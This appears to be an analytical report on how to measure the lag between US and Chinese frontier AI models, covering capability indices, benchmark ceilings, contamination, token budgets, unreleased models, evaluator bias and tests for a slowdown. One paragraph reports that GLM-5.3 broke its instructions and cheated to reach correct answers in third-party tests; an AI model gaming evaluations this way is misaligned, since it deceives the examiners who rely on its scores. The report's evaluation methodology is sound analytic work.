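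The measured lag depends heavily on the day of measurement. On July 15, the best Chinese model in the September table was Alibaba's Qwen3.7-Max, at 153.55. The US lead was 8.9 points, or 7.7 months by interpolation. One day later, it was 5.2 points, or 4.9 months. By September 1, neither country had beaten its own best score, so the gap was still 5.2 points, but the lag had grown to 6.4 months because time had passed. An accurate report could therefore give a lag of about five, six or eight months, depending on the day that summer. An average over every day in a period more fairly describes how far behind a country usually is.

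### Brackets and trend lines

A bracket uses only the two US models nearest to the follower's score. We can instead draw a line through the leader's record-setting models and read off when it reached that score. Epoch's line for US models since September 2024 reaches Kimi K3's score of 157.33 around February 10, which puts the model 5.1 months behind, close to the 4.9 months from interpolation.

scaling01 went further and fitted lines to both countries. In July, this gave a lag of 6.1 months on the ECI, compared with 5.3 by interpolation. The difference was larger on the Artificial Analysis index, where the trend lines gave 2.9 months and interpolation gave 1.5.

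scaling01 prefers trend lines because they depend less on two particular releases and show whether the gap is growing or shrinking. But their answer depends on the shape of the curve. A straight line suits the ECI, which has no upper limit, whereas scaling01 used an S-shaped curve for the Artificial Analysis index because nothing can score above 100.

A trend line also reacts slowly. If Kimi K3 marked the start of faster Chinese progress, it would take several more strong models for the line to show it fully. If it was an unusually good release, the bracket made China look closer than it usually is. To detect a change, it makes sense to calculate both and watch whether the next few releases stay nearer to the bracket or return to the line.

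### Why published answers differ

Kimi K3's lag on the Artificial Analysis index is 1.5 months, less than a third of its lag on the ECI, but its scores on the two scales are similar. Before Epoch had tested the model, scaling01 converted its Artificial Analysis score into an ECI score and got 158.3, a point above the September figure.

The difference comes from when US models reached Kimi K3's score on each index. The bracket of 1.2 to 1.6 months on the Artificial Analysis index matches the release dates of Fable 5 and Opus 4.8, and no US model before Fable 5 had scored higher than Kimi K3 there. On the ECI, Opus 4.8 is also about level with Kimi K3, at 157.73, but GPT-5.4 Pro, which scored higher than both, came out almost three months before Opus 4.8.

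Epoch AI's seven-month average for China covers 2023 to December 2025, so it doesn't include Kimi K3. For each day, Epoch measured the time since the leading US model's score was last no higher than the best Chinese score, treating scores within one point as equal. The longest lag, 14 months, ran from GPT-4's release in March 2023 until a Chinese model passed it in May 2024. That figure also depends on the version of the score table and the one-point tolerance. In the September 2026 table, the first Chinese model to score above the original GPT-4 is Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B, from September 2024, which would make the lag 18 months.

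Epoch estimates shorter lags for open-weight models, at three months on average from January 2023 to October 2025 and four from January to May 2026. People often quote these as estimates for China because nearly all leading Chinese models are open-weight. But Meta, a US company, also released strong open-weight models in the earlier period. On July 23, 2024, Meta's Llama 3.1-405B was about two months behind the frontier, with a score of 129.0 in the September table. The best Chinese model at that time scored 125.3, still below the original GPT-4.

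The four-month estimate also uses a lenient rule. Epoch AI counts an open-weight model as having caught up with an older closed model if it does better in at least 5 percent of the resampled runs, so the closed model counts as ahead only if it is clearly better. Requiring a higher score raises the average from four months to six. The 8-point gap over the same period, with a 90 percent interval of 7 to 11, doesn't depend on this rule.

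Kimi K3 shows how much the rule matters. All of these lags are for July 16 and use the September table.

| Rule for dating the US equivalent | Date | Lag in months |
| --- | --- | --- |
| First US model that was clearly better | April 23 | 2.8 |
| First US model with a higher score | March 5 | 4.4 |
| Interpolation between the two neighbours | about February 18 | 4.9 |
| US trend line | about February 10 | 5.1 |
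| Last US record below Kimi K3's score | February 5 | 5.3 |

The first row resembles Epoch's lenient rule. It treats errors as independent, which gives Kimi K3 about a 3 percent chance of being stronger than GPT-5.5 Pro, just under the 5 percent limit. The second row is closest to the definition of time lag. Interpolation works well for a single headline figure because the result doesn't jump by a month when a score moves slightly past a neighbouring score.

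Some estimates also use a model that was not the follower's best. CAISI estimated a gap of eight months, and The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race* contrasts this with independent measurements of a roughly constant gap. CAISI's estimate was for DeepSeek V4 Pro, which scores 149.2 in the September table. Moonshot's Kimi K2.6, released four days earlier, scores 151.0.

### Gaps in percent

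The most widely quoted figures are percentages, which are also the hardest to interpret. Stanford University's 2026 AI Index, an annual survey of the field, said the gap between the best US and Chinese models had "effectively closed", with the US ahead by 2.7 percent as of March. China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) cites Stanford as saying that models from the two countries had traded places at the top several times since early 2025. On the ECI, however, every frontier model since 2023 has been American. The September table shows that the US led by 10.3 points in mid-March 2026, or 8.6 months by interpolation. The lead in points was twice the gap that Kimi K3 left in July.

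A small percentage gap can be noticeable, depending on the rating scale. Kimi K3's Arena rating for front-end coding is 2.9 percent higher than Fable 5's, which corresponds to winning 57 percent of votes. If Stanford's 2.7 percent is a difference between ratings of about 1,500, the US model would win about 56 percent of the time. That would be a modest lead among voters, and we couldn't use it to work out how many months China needed to catch up.

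Bloomberg Intelligence, the research arm of the financial news company, also tracks the gap between US and Chinese AI. According to The Next Web's *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%*, the gap averaged 10 to 15 percent over the 12 months before June 2026, then fell from 9 percent in May to 6 percent in June. Bloomberg's figure is several times Stanford's for the same spring.

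The 3 percent gap that newspapers reported in October also comes from Bloomberg Intelligence. *DeepSeek新模型V4.1 Flash发力，中美顶尖AI模型跑分差距缩至3%* (2026), a Chinese news report from 凤凰网, gives the underlying scores. On LiveBench, a set of questions, puzzles and tasks, DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash scored 81.1 and Anthropic's best model scored 83.4. The difference is 2.3 points, or 2.8 percent of Anthropic's score.

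The gap looks larger when measured by points lost. DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash lost 18.9 points and Anthropic's model lost 16.6, so DeepSeek's lost 14 percent more. V4.1 Flash ranked sixth, and only three of the top 15 models were Chinese. Bloomberg Intelligence analyst Robert Lea considered the model comparable to the leading US systems, and on LiveBench that seems fair. But expressing the gap as a time lag would require the date when a US model first scored 81.1. Because several models scored within 2.3 points of each other, a small change in the score could change that date a lot.

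### The newest estimates

The autumn estimates of the gap in months differ widely. Zhang Yaqin, who founded Tsinghua University's Institute for AI Industry Research, told China Daily that China was about two to three months behind, or roughly one generation of models. This is his expert judgment, and he gave no scale for it.

Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* bases its estimate on a version of the ECI for cybersecurity. Mantell and Stewart (2026) give the scores in *The Epoch Brief*. GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Z.ai, scored 160, between GPT-5.4 from March (157) and two models from April, GPT-5.5 (162) and Mythos Preview (165). The best closed models had reached 171 by October, 11 points above GLM-5.3. The lag is easy to check, but it applies only to cybersecurity, and Mantell and Stewart warn that some scores come from only a few tests.

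The general US frontier also moved quickly. GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 shared the top ECI score of 169 in October, and Claude Fable 5.2 reached 174 on November 9. Bogaart and colleagues put the average shift from the new Bayesian method at only about one point for models stronger than GPT-4, so these scores can be roughly compared with those in the September table. A Chinese model that matched Fable 5's 162.5 on November 9 would have been five months behind, about the same lag as Kimi K3 in July. But it would have been more than 11 points below Fable 5.2, over twice Kimi K3's distance from the frontier.

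## Checking whether the measurement misleads

An analyst can do all of this arithmetic correctly and still get a wrong answer if the test scores are misleading. In DeepSeek's own benchmark results from April 2026, V4 Pro matched US models that were about two months old. When CAISI (2026) ran its own tests, V4 Pro matched GPT-5, which was about eight months old.

A constant measurement error shifts the estimated lag without changing its trend. A steady gap can appear to shrink only if the error changes, so it helps to check whether each error has grown as well as how large it is.

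### Tests that are almost solved

Near a test's ceiling, the follower's score gets closer to the leader's even if the difference in ability stays the same. Odds (the chance of solving a task divided by the chance of failing it) show that difference better than percentages do.

Suppose one model solves 90 percent of a test's tasks and another solves 97 percent, and all the tasks are equally hard. The weaker model's odds of solving a task are 9 to 1, and the stronger model's are about 32 to 1, or 3.6 times as high. Item response scales use the natural logarithm of the odds, so the difference between the models is 3.48 − 2.20 = 1.28. On a harder or easier test, the same difference of 1.28 can produce a very different gap in percentage points.

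| Test | Weaker model | Stronger model | Gap in percentage points |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Hard | 50% | 78% | 28 |
| Easier | 90% | 97% | 7 |
| Almost solved | 97% | 99% | 2 |

Two developers can also move down this table on a single test as they release better models. If both improve at the same pace, the gap between their scores falls from 28 points to 2 even though the follower has not caught up.

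CAISI's mathematics tests, which use problems from high-school competitions, are too easy to show much difference between the models it compared. In CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026), all five models scored at least 95 percent on all three tests. GLM-5.2, from Z.ai (also known as Zhipu), beat Anthropic's Mythos Preview on one of them, by 97.8 percent to 95.0. The gap was much larger on PortBench, a harder software test, where Mythos Preview scored 80 percent and GLM-5.2 scored 42.

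Converting the mathematics scores to odds doesn't make them a reliable way to compare models. GPT-5.5 scored 98.7 percent on the Stanford Math Tournament problems and DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 95.7, so GPT-5.5's odds were 3.4 times as high. But shifting each score by its standard error, about one percentage point, can change that ratio to anything from 1.5 to 10. The wording of the prompt also matters more than the choice of model. CAISI used a prompt from Z.ai that specifies the answer format, and scores were 5 to 10 percent lower without it. No two of the five models were that far apart on any of the three tests.

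A test has probably hit its ceiling when models' scores bunch together near 100 percent on it but remain far apart on other tests. CAISI's results for Kimi K2 Thinking, which Moonshot released in November 2025, show this pattern. The model beat GPT-5 on the Stanford problems, 93.1 percent to 91.8, but solved only 40 percent of the tasks in Cybench, a hacking test, while GPT-5 solved 73.5 percent. Anyone tracking the gap should drop tests like the Stanford one, or give them very little weight, and add harder ones.

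Models can quickly reach the top score on harder tests too. The UK AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) gives results for the hardest simulated network the institute had built. GPT-5.6 Sol never solved it, while GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra both solved it in every run that finished, so the test can't show whether the newer Astra model is better. A test that gives credit for partial progress can measure a wider range of ability, at both the low and high ends. The institute's older network, The Last Ones, has 32 steps, so it can distinguish between two models that both fail to finish.

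### Tests that developers can prepare for

A model's training data may contain a test's questions or answers, a problem known as contamination. Developers can also train on similar tasks without using the real questions, or publish only the results that make their model look good. Any of these could help explain why DeepSeek's results implied a lag of two months while CAISI's implied eight months. In CAISI's comparison, V4 Pro is roughly on par with the US models on the benchmarks that DeepSeek chose to report, but not on the others, which DeepSeek left out.

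The usual remedy is a held-out benchmark, whose questions are not public. CAISI built one called PortBench. The model must rewrite a working command-line program in another programming language, and hidden test cases determine its score. SWE-Bench Verified also tests software engineering, but its 489 problems come from well-known public projects, so the solutions are on the internet. The table compares CAISI's results on the two benchmarks.

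| Model | SWE-Bench Verified (public) | PortBench (held out) | Drop |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.5 | 81 | 78 | 3 |
| Mythos Preview | 90 | 80 | 10 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 79 | 60 | 19 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 87 | 61 | 26 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 74 | 44 | 30 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 73 | 41 | 32 |
| GLM-5.2 | 75 | 42 | 34 |

DeepSeek V4 Pro was 7 points behind GPT-5.5 on the public test and 34 points behind on PortBench. PortBench may be better at separating strong models from weaker ones, since GPT-5.4 mini, a small American model, has almost the same two scores as V4 Pro, and Opus 4.8 drops nearly as far. These results don't support the conclusion that DeepSeek trained on the public test. The drop between the two tests also doesn't seem to have grown. It was 30 points for V4 Pro in April and 34 for GLM-5.2 in June, a difference well within the margin of error.

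GLM-5.2 shows how much the choice of test can matter. Z.ai placed the model's coding ability between Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8. According to ChinaTechNews' *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026), it topped a global ranking for agentic coding, and its success helped lower Bloomberg Intelligence's estimate of the US lead to 6 percent. But on PortBench, it was 19 points behind Opus 4.8. CAISI judged GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, to be about as capable overall as GPT-5.2 from December 2025, a lag of six months.

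Replacing old questions with new ones doesn't fully solve the problem. *Design*, a textbook chapter from Stanford AIMS Lab, treats testing as a game in which the examiner moves first and the developer responds. It explains that developers who know what kind of questions to expect can exploit a test even if the questions are new. It recommends that examiners publish what they want to measure and some stand-ins for the test, but keep the questions and the way they choose them private.

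A developer's claims may also be partly right. Zhipu reported that GLM-5.3 scored 84.5 percent on CyberGym, a test of finding software flaws. That was just above the 83.8 percent of Anthropic's Mythos 5, according to ChinaTechNews' *Chinese AI Giant Zhipu Unveils GLM-5.3, Edging Past Western Rivals* (2026). But SC Media's *Chinese AI model GLM-5.3 shows advanced bug-finding capabilities* (2026) adds that GLM-5.3 did worse than Western models on other security and coding tests. A month later, Anthropic's own tests, published in Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026), *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, compared the model with Mythos Preview, from April, rather than with Mythos 5, from June. The model was clearly strong, but the developer's chosen test made it look about two months closer to the frontier.

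Some models cheat during tests. *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes tests by the company Irregular in which GLM-5.3 broke its instructions. A score based only on final answers would count correct answers obtained this way as successes. Examiners can catch the cheating by reading the records of each run, but they have to apply the same rule to the leader's models, or the correction will bias the comparison.

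### Effort, token budgets and cost

Most leading models reason in writing before they answer, and they often do better when they can write more. Developers offer several levels of reasoning effort, and examiners set a limit on tokens, the pieces of text that a model reads and writes. If a follower runs its new model at maximum effort and compares it with a US model at an ordinary setting, part of the apparent gain comes from the extra effort.

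CAISI therefore ran the models at very high or maximum effort and set the same limits for all of them. V4 Pro and its American rivals could each use a weighted total of one million tokens per task on PortBench and half that on SWE-Bench Verified. CAISI warns that its SWE-Bench scores tend to be lower than other evaluators', probably because of differences in prompts, supporting software and token limits, so it makes no sense to subtract a CAISI score from a developer's published score.

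A low token limit can make a follower look closer to the frontier than it is. In UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, GLM-5.2 kept pace with Opus 4.6 on The Last Ones up to step 11 and then stalled. With a lower limit, the test would have ended with the two models level, which would put GLM-5.2 four months behind. With up to 100 million tokens per run, GLM-5.2 got only as far as the older Opus 4.5, which puts it almost seven months behind. The best way to guard against this is to plot each model's progress against the tokens it has used. If one curve has flattened and the other is still rising, a bigger budget will widen the gap.

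Raising the token limit doesn't always change how models compare. UK AISI also gave the models short hacking tasks with a limit of 2.5 million tokens per attempt. It then repeated the comparison with a larger set of tasks and a limit of 50 million tokens, and each Chinese model matched the same US models as before.

A ranking of what each model can do for $50 would favour Chinese models much more than a ranking of the best each country can do. UK AISI estimated that a run of 100 million tokens cost about $85 with Opus 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro, so a user could make about 71 attempts with V4 Pro for the price of one Opus run. The $50 ranking could also show China catching up simply because Chinese companies had cut their prices. In September 2025, CAISI found that one US model cost 35 percent less on average than DeepSeek's best model for similar performance. By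 May 2026, V4 Pro was cheaper on five of seven tests than GPT-5.4 mini, the most cost-competitive US model of similar ability.

### Finished models that the leader has not released

Public scores can also mislead because a lab may finish a model long before releasing it. If US labs begin holding their models back two months longer, the measured lag falls by up to two months even though the pace of development hasn't changed.

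Mythos Preview is the best-documented case. Anthropic announced it in April 2026, six weeks after its staff were first able to use a version. The company gave it only to selected organisations, so that they could repair their software before attackers had anything similar. Anthropic's first publicly available model of similar general strength was Fable 5, released on June 9. Reports of GLM-5.3's launch appeared on August 16. If GLM-5.3 matched Mythos Preview at hacking, its lag depends on whether we count from the start of Anthropic's internal use, the April announcement or the release of Fable 5.

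| Date for the US model | GLM-5.3's lag |
| --- | --- |
| February 24, internal use of Mythos Preview | 5.7 months |
| April 7, restricted release of Mythos Preview | 4.3 months |
| June 9, public release of Fable 5 | 2.2 months |

The choice of start date matters for policy. A joint report from the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) compares GLM-5.3 with Mythos Preview to argue that China is no longer "safely six months behind" in cybersecurity. That is right if the lag is measured from Mythos Preview's restricted release, but the lag was still about six months if measured from its first internal use.

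Competition between US labs limits this distortion. OpenAI released GPT-5.5 to the public on April 23, and it scored higher than GLM-5.3 on Epoch AI's cybersecurity scale, so the lag behind public US models was at least 3.8 months, even without counting Anthropic's restricted model. Leaving out restricted models would hardly change the software gap but would make the hacking gap look much smaller. In CAISI's July results, Mythos Preview beat GPT-5.5 by only 2 points on the software benchmark PortBench, but by 16 points (57 to 41) on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn a known flaw into a working attack.

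When a lab publishes the date on which its staff first used a model, analysts can calculate the lag from either that date or the public release date. If the lag by public dates shrinks while the lag by internal dates stays the same, the leader is holding models back for longer. But Chinese labs also have unreleased models, and outsiders rarely know when the labs finished them. Comparing an American internal date with a Chinese public one overstates the lag. Public dates are therefore the safer basis for a headline figure, with internal dates as a check.

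### The government tests of Kimi K3

In July 2026, UK AISI / CAISI tested Kimi K3 on ExploitBench, which uses 41 flaws in the part of Chrome that runs web pages' code. A model earns credit for each stage it reaches, and the most serious stage is arbitrary code execution, or full control over what the target runs. Kimi K3 scored 32 percent. It achieved arbitrary code execution in none of the 41 tasks, while the strongest models did so in 20 on average. In another test, The Last Ones, Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, while the best US models reached step 28.5.

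The count of 0 against 20 exaggerates the gap because it ignores everything a model achieves before the last stage. The overall scores show the gap better. The Decoder reports an average of 76.2 percent for the leading US models. Kimi K3 also finished The Last Ones once in ten attempts, compared with six and seven times for the most capable closed models that UK AISI had tested earlier.

This is a weak estimate of the lag. Shen (2026), in *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*, notes that the leading US models were unnamed, so nobody can look up their release dates and calculate a time lag. The unnamed models scored 44 points above Kimi K3, but in CAISI's report two weeks earlier, GPT-5.5 had scored 41 percent on the same benchmark, only 9 points above Kimi K3's later result. GLM-5.2's score also rose from 21.4 to 24.4 percent between the two reports,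 more than its standard error of 0.9 would suggest, so the test setup may have changed.

The agencies estimated Kimi K3's overall hacking ability from ExploitBench alone and gave that estimate a wider margin of error than the other models' estimates. They also turned off the US models' outer safeguards, because a refusal would otherwise count as a failure. That is the right choice for measuring ability, but the public can't use those models without the safeguards.

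### Is CAISI a fair examiner?

CAISI is part of a government that wants US companies to win. When it published its first DeepSeek evaluation in 2025, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said it showed that "American AI dominates", and the announcement described CAISI as part of the effort to advance American leadership. Outsiders can't check PortBench because its questions are private. CAISI said in May 2026 that it would publish a detailed description later.

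The choice of fields also affects the result. CAISI gives equal weight to hacking, software, science, abstract reasoning and mathematics. According to DeepSeek's data, V4 Pro is level with Opus 4.6. On CAISI's tests, V4 Pro beat Opus 4.6 in all three mathematics contests and one of two science tests, but lost clearly in hacking, software and abstract reasoning.

CAISI estimates abilities rather than averaging percentages, but a simple average shows how much the weights matter. Opus 4.6 leads by 7.7 points if each field counts equally, by 4.8 if each of the nine tests counts equally, and by only 2.4 if hacking and abstract reasoning are left out. The mathematics tests also shrink the average lead, because they are almost solved and leave little room for a gap.

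CAISI's main answer to suspicions of bias is that it fixed its list of tests in advance, so it couldn't look at the results and then pick the tests on which DeepSeek did badly. The list could still happen to suit American models. CAISI also reproduced one of DeepSeek's published scores to check that it was running V4 Pro properly.

The statistical methods also have weaknesses. Guidance that CAISI helped to write in February 2026, as summarised by Future Ethics, asks examiners to choose an explicit statistical model and disclose its assumptions, and CAISI's DeepSeek report does this. Its statistical model assumes that the chance of success depends only on the difference between an AI model's ability and a task's difficulty. Unlike the ECI, it has no separate slope for tests that distinguish more sharply between AI models. CAISI also had only 35 AI models to compare, and *Can We Trust Item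 Response Theory for AI Evaluation?* (Jiang, Kwon and colleagues, 2026) points out that the standard tools were built for human exams, which have many more test-takers and far fewer questions.

The best defence of the eight-month figure comes from Epoch AI, a private group whose method differs from CAISI's. Its September table also places V4 Pro next to GPT-5, with ECI scores of 149.2 and 150. The agreement isn't conclusive. The essay *General capability* argues that the models of the day shape the benchmarks, so two indices can share the same error. But the agreement makes it hard to believe that CAISI produced the lag by choosing unfair tests.

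Political interest could also push the numbers in either direction, since a large lead suits officials who want to celebrate American AI and a small one suits those who want to restrict Chinese models. The House committee's report sided with the second group and drew on CAISI's finding that GLM-5.3 was the most cyber-capable open-weight model so far.

### Results since August

UK AISI, which belongs to another government and builds its own tests, has found shorter lags than CAISI's eight months, though only for open-weight models and only in hacking. In July, it estimated that GLM-5.2 and V4 Pro were four to seven months behind, compared with six to ten for models from January to September 2025. The lag was shorter on 70 narrow tasks than in the simulated networks. UK AISI trusts the narrow tasks more because there are more of them, and thinks its setup slightly underestimated the open models.

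The newest result, from December 8, is UK AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026), which finds the two models about equal on three new simulated networks with stronger defences. Moonshot released Kimi K3.1 Pro in October and Anthropic released Mythos 5 in June, so the lag is a little over four months. UK AISI concludes that the gap has "broadly held" since July.

Some of these comparisons are based on only a few runs. AIAIAI.FYI's *UK AISI says open-weight Kimi K3.1 Pro matches Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reports that, on one network, Kimi K3.1 Pro finished three of ten attempts and Mythos 5 finished two. With so few attempts, Kimi's true success rate could be anywhere from 7 to 65 percent, and Mythos 5's from 3 to 56 percent.

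Hacking tests may also understate Moonshot's general capabilities. Maier (2026) reports in *Kimi K3.1 Pro* that the company deliberately reduced the model's ability to write working exploits before releasing its parameters. On the other hand, Mythos 5 was no longer the frontier model by December. Neither Mythos 5 nor Kimi K3.1 Pro could finish Zero Energy, a network that GPT-6 Astra solved in every completed run.

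## Testing whether the leading US labs have slowed

For almost three months in the summer of 2026, the leading US labs seemed to have stalled. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 set an ECI record of 162.48 on June 9, and no model in Epoch AI's table of September 1 had beaten it. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, released on July 9, scored 1.4 points below the record, and Claude Opus 5, released two weeks later, scored 0.9 points below it. The Chinese model Kimi K3 came out between the two, so analysts had good reason to ask whether China was catching up because the US labs had slowed down.

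A few months without a record score could be ordinary variation, so showing a lasting slowdown takes a longer series of scores and a test that can tell the two apart.

### How to test for a change of pace

To test for a slowdown, an analyst can plot the leaders' record scores against their release dates, then fit one straight line and, separately, two lines that meet at a bend, with the date of the bend chosen to fit the scores best. The bent line always fits at least as well because it is more flexible. The analyst can use two standard measures, AIC and BIC, to judge whether it fits well enough to justify the extra flexibility. Both add a penalty for each number that has to be estimated, and lower values are better.

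Epoch AI ran this test on 17 record scores from December 2021 to December 2025. The best-fitting bend was in April 2024, when the pace rose from 8.3 points a year to 15.5. Adding the bend lowered AIC from 48.8 to 43.6 and BIC from 50.4 to 47.0. When Epoch resampled the records 2,000 times, the bent line had the lower AIC in about 90 percent of the samples and the lower BIC in about 80 percent.

The pace had nearly doubled, and Epoch had 20 months of data from after the change. Even so, the 90 percent interval for the speed-up ran from 1.3 to 3.1 times, and the change could have come at any point between March 2023 and August 2024. A slowdown to half the pace would probably be about as hard to detect as a doubling.

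A second approach is to test how well each curve predicts scores it wasn't fitted to. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) compares eight curves, from a straight line to one that reaches infinity at a fixed date. Epoch fitted each curve to the early data, measured its errors over the next six months, then added another data point and repeated this. It also tried several ways of choosing the data, because a lab that releases models more often can appear to progress faster.

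The test is worth repeating on several measures that still have room to rise. Epoch used four. Progress sped up on three of them once reasoning models arrived in late 2024: the ECI, a mathematics index, and a measure of how long a software task a model can handle. On each of these three, reasoning models made a one-off jump and then improved two to three times as fast as other models. The fourth, based on WeirdML, showed no change. WeirdML gives a model only five attempts at each problem and no outside tools, conditions that labs haven't focused their training on. But Epoch had only about a year of WeirdML scores from before reasoning models, so it could easily have missed a change.

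### How long a real slowdown would take to show

If the frontier's pace fell from 14 ECI points a year to 7, the frontier would be 1.75 points below where it would otherwise have been after three months, 3.5 points below after six months, and 7 points below after a year. The 90 percent intervals around recent records extend two to three points in each direction, so we could learn almost nothing from the three-month shortfall.

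Epoch publishes a trend line with a band that should contain the next record 90 percent of the time if the old pace continues. The line stood at 161.95 on June 9, 2026. If the pace had halved that day, the frontier would have reached the bottom of the band in mid-December. Even then, a new record would have had only about an even chance of falling below the band.

A test that uses all the records is more sensitive than one that uses only the latest. The table shows how long such a test would need to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the fall from 14 to 7, with a 5 percent risk of a false alarm. It assumes that there are 13 earlier records over 21 months, as in Epoch's data, and that the analyst knows when the slowdown would have begun.

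| Typical distance of a record from the trend | A new record every two months | A new record every four months |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1.2 points | 6 months | 8 months |
| 2 points | 12 months | 12 months |
| 3 points | 18 months | 20 months |

Since September 2024, the records have typically been about 1.2 points from Epoch's line, which would put us in the first row of the table. That row is probably too optimistic, because nobody knows when a slowdown started and the scores change with each update of the index. Detecting a halving of the pace would more realistically take a year, and smaller slowdowns take longer. Even with 1.2 points of scatter and a record every two months, a fall from 14 to 10.5 points a year would take 14 months to detect.

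### Two earlier alarms

In November 2024, The Information and Bloomberg reported that OpenAI's next large model, code-named Orion, had improved on its predecessors less than the company had hoped. Bloomberg described similar trouble at Google and Anthropic. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, told Reuters that the gains from scaling up pre-training, the first and largest stage of training, had levelled off.

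The reports were mostly right about pre-training. OpenAI released Orion in February 2025 as GPT-4.5, and it scores 137.63 in the September table. That is 11.4 points above the original GPT-4, which was almost two years older, so the gain was just under 6 points a year. But this was no worse than before, since GPT-4.5 was 2 points above the trend line for models that don't reason at length before answering.

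Meanwhile, reasoning models had sped up progress at the frontier. OpenAI's o1 came out in December 2024, a month after the reports, and scored 142.67. That was 6 points above the company's o1-mini from September, and GPT-4.5 scored well below it. Anyone who judged the labs by their largest pre-training runs would have concluded that they were slowing while overall progress was accelerating.

GPT-5's score of 150.00 at its release in August 2025 was almost exactly what Epoch's trend line gives for that day, 150.07, and 24 points above GPT-4's. The release still renewed fears of a slowdown. People had waited more than two years for a successor to GPT-4, and many users and commentators were disappointed. Critics such as the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus saw GPT-5 as further evidence that making models bigger was no longer enough. It seemed like a small step partly because OpenAI had released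 several strong models in between, and the best of them, o3-pro, was only 2.5 points behind.

Over the next three months the record fell behind the trend, which seemed to prove the critics right, but two new models then brought it back. GPT-5 Pro raised the record by just 0.3 points in October, and by November 17 the record was 3.7 points below the trend, outside Epoch's 90 percent band. Google released Gemini 3 Pro the next day, raising the record by 2.8 points, and OpenAI's GPT-5.2 Pro added another 2.0 in December.

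An analyst who compared the standing record with the trend on November 17 would have raised a false alarm. A record falls further behind the trend every day until someone beats it, so comparing each new record with the trend on its release date is safer.

### The pace up to June 2026

The frontier has gained 14 points a year since the first reasoning models, more than twice the 6 points a year that Epoch AI found for models without reasoning. This rate shows no recent decline. The frontier gained 14.8 points a year in the 11 months from o1-mini to GPT-5, and 14.9 a year from GPT-5 to Fable 5 (12.48 points in 306 days).

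METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, measures progress by time horizon, which is the length of task, in human working time, that a model can complete half the time. According to *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR pays skilled professionals to attempt most of the tasks and records how long they take. It then fits a curve for each model relating its chance of success to task length. METR (2026) estimated that the time horizon doubled about every 131 days for models since 2023, compared with 165 days on its older set of tasks.

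These measurements are no longer much use for detecting a slowdown, because the tasks are almost too easy for the best models. METR warns that values above 16 hours are unreliable, and the last update its page lists is from May 8, 2026. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* counts only five of 228 tasks that take people 16 hours or more, and reports that there is no robust figure for GPT-5.6 Sol.

The newsletter Understanding AI points out that METR's February interval for Claude Opus 4.6 runs from five hours to 66. At one doubling every 131 days, that range covers 16 months of progress. The method of analysis also matters more than it used to. In March, METR (2026) corrected a modelling mistake, which lowered the horizons of recent models by up to 20 percent and those of older ones by less. Comparing uncorrected results for early models with corrected results for recent ones would show a small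 slowdown that never happened.

Time horizons up to that point show little sign that the labs had slowed. Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, placed Opus 4.6 slightly above the trend at a 50 percent success rate, and on the trend or just below it at the stricter 80 percent rate.

The Remote Labor Index has more room to rise. It tests whether AI systems can complete freelance projects, such as architectural drawings, animations and web applications. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 464*, reports that the best success rate rose from 2.5 percent in October 2025 to 16.1 percent in July 2026, when Fable 5 took the lead. Steady progress can multiply a low score quickly, so this rise doesn't prove an acceleration, but it would be hard to reconcile with a slowdown.

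Scores on one of the hardest mathematics tests have risen so much that they are now close to the maximum. The Decoder's *Claude Fable 5 outpaces GPT-5.5 by 13 points on FrontierMath's toughest problems* reports that Fable 5 scored 88 percent on the test's top tier. In early 2026, Claude Opus 4.5 scored below 10 percent on the same tier.

New research is harder to count but has no such ceiling. When OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra in September, it published two further results on the gaps between prime numbers, along with record scores in mathematics and science. Lee gives Astra 170 on the ECI's mathematics scale, also a record. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that 25 percent of new mathematics preprints acknowledged using AI in August 2026, up from 4 percent in April, and 6 percent credited it with a substantial contribution to the research. Part of the rise may be because mathematicians are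 more willing to admit using AI, but that is unlikely to explain most of a sixfold increase in four months.

### Did the frontier speed up again?

METR staff spent 11 weeks at Anthropic between August and October 2026 and saw data on unreleased models. In the resulting report, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR estimated how quickly Anthropic's models had improved on the company's own version of the ECI.

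Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that Anthropic's scores have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, with a 95 percent interval of 1.5 to 2.8. It also reports METR's guess that AI's help with research accounts for about 80 percent of the current acceleration. Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) adds that METR is confident that faster growth in training compute doesn't explain the acceleration.

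Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, goes further and thinks Anthropic has already passed the threshold for "dramatic acceleration" in its safety policy. The policy defines this as progress at twice the fastest rate the company sustained before AI contributed much to research. Cotra has colleagues at METR but did not work on the assessment or see the redacted parts.

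Conclusions about the whole US frontier should be more cautious. The estimate falls to 1.4 when METR includes models from every developer, and it ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on the method. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders can't check it.

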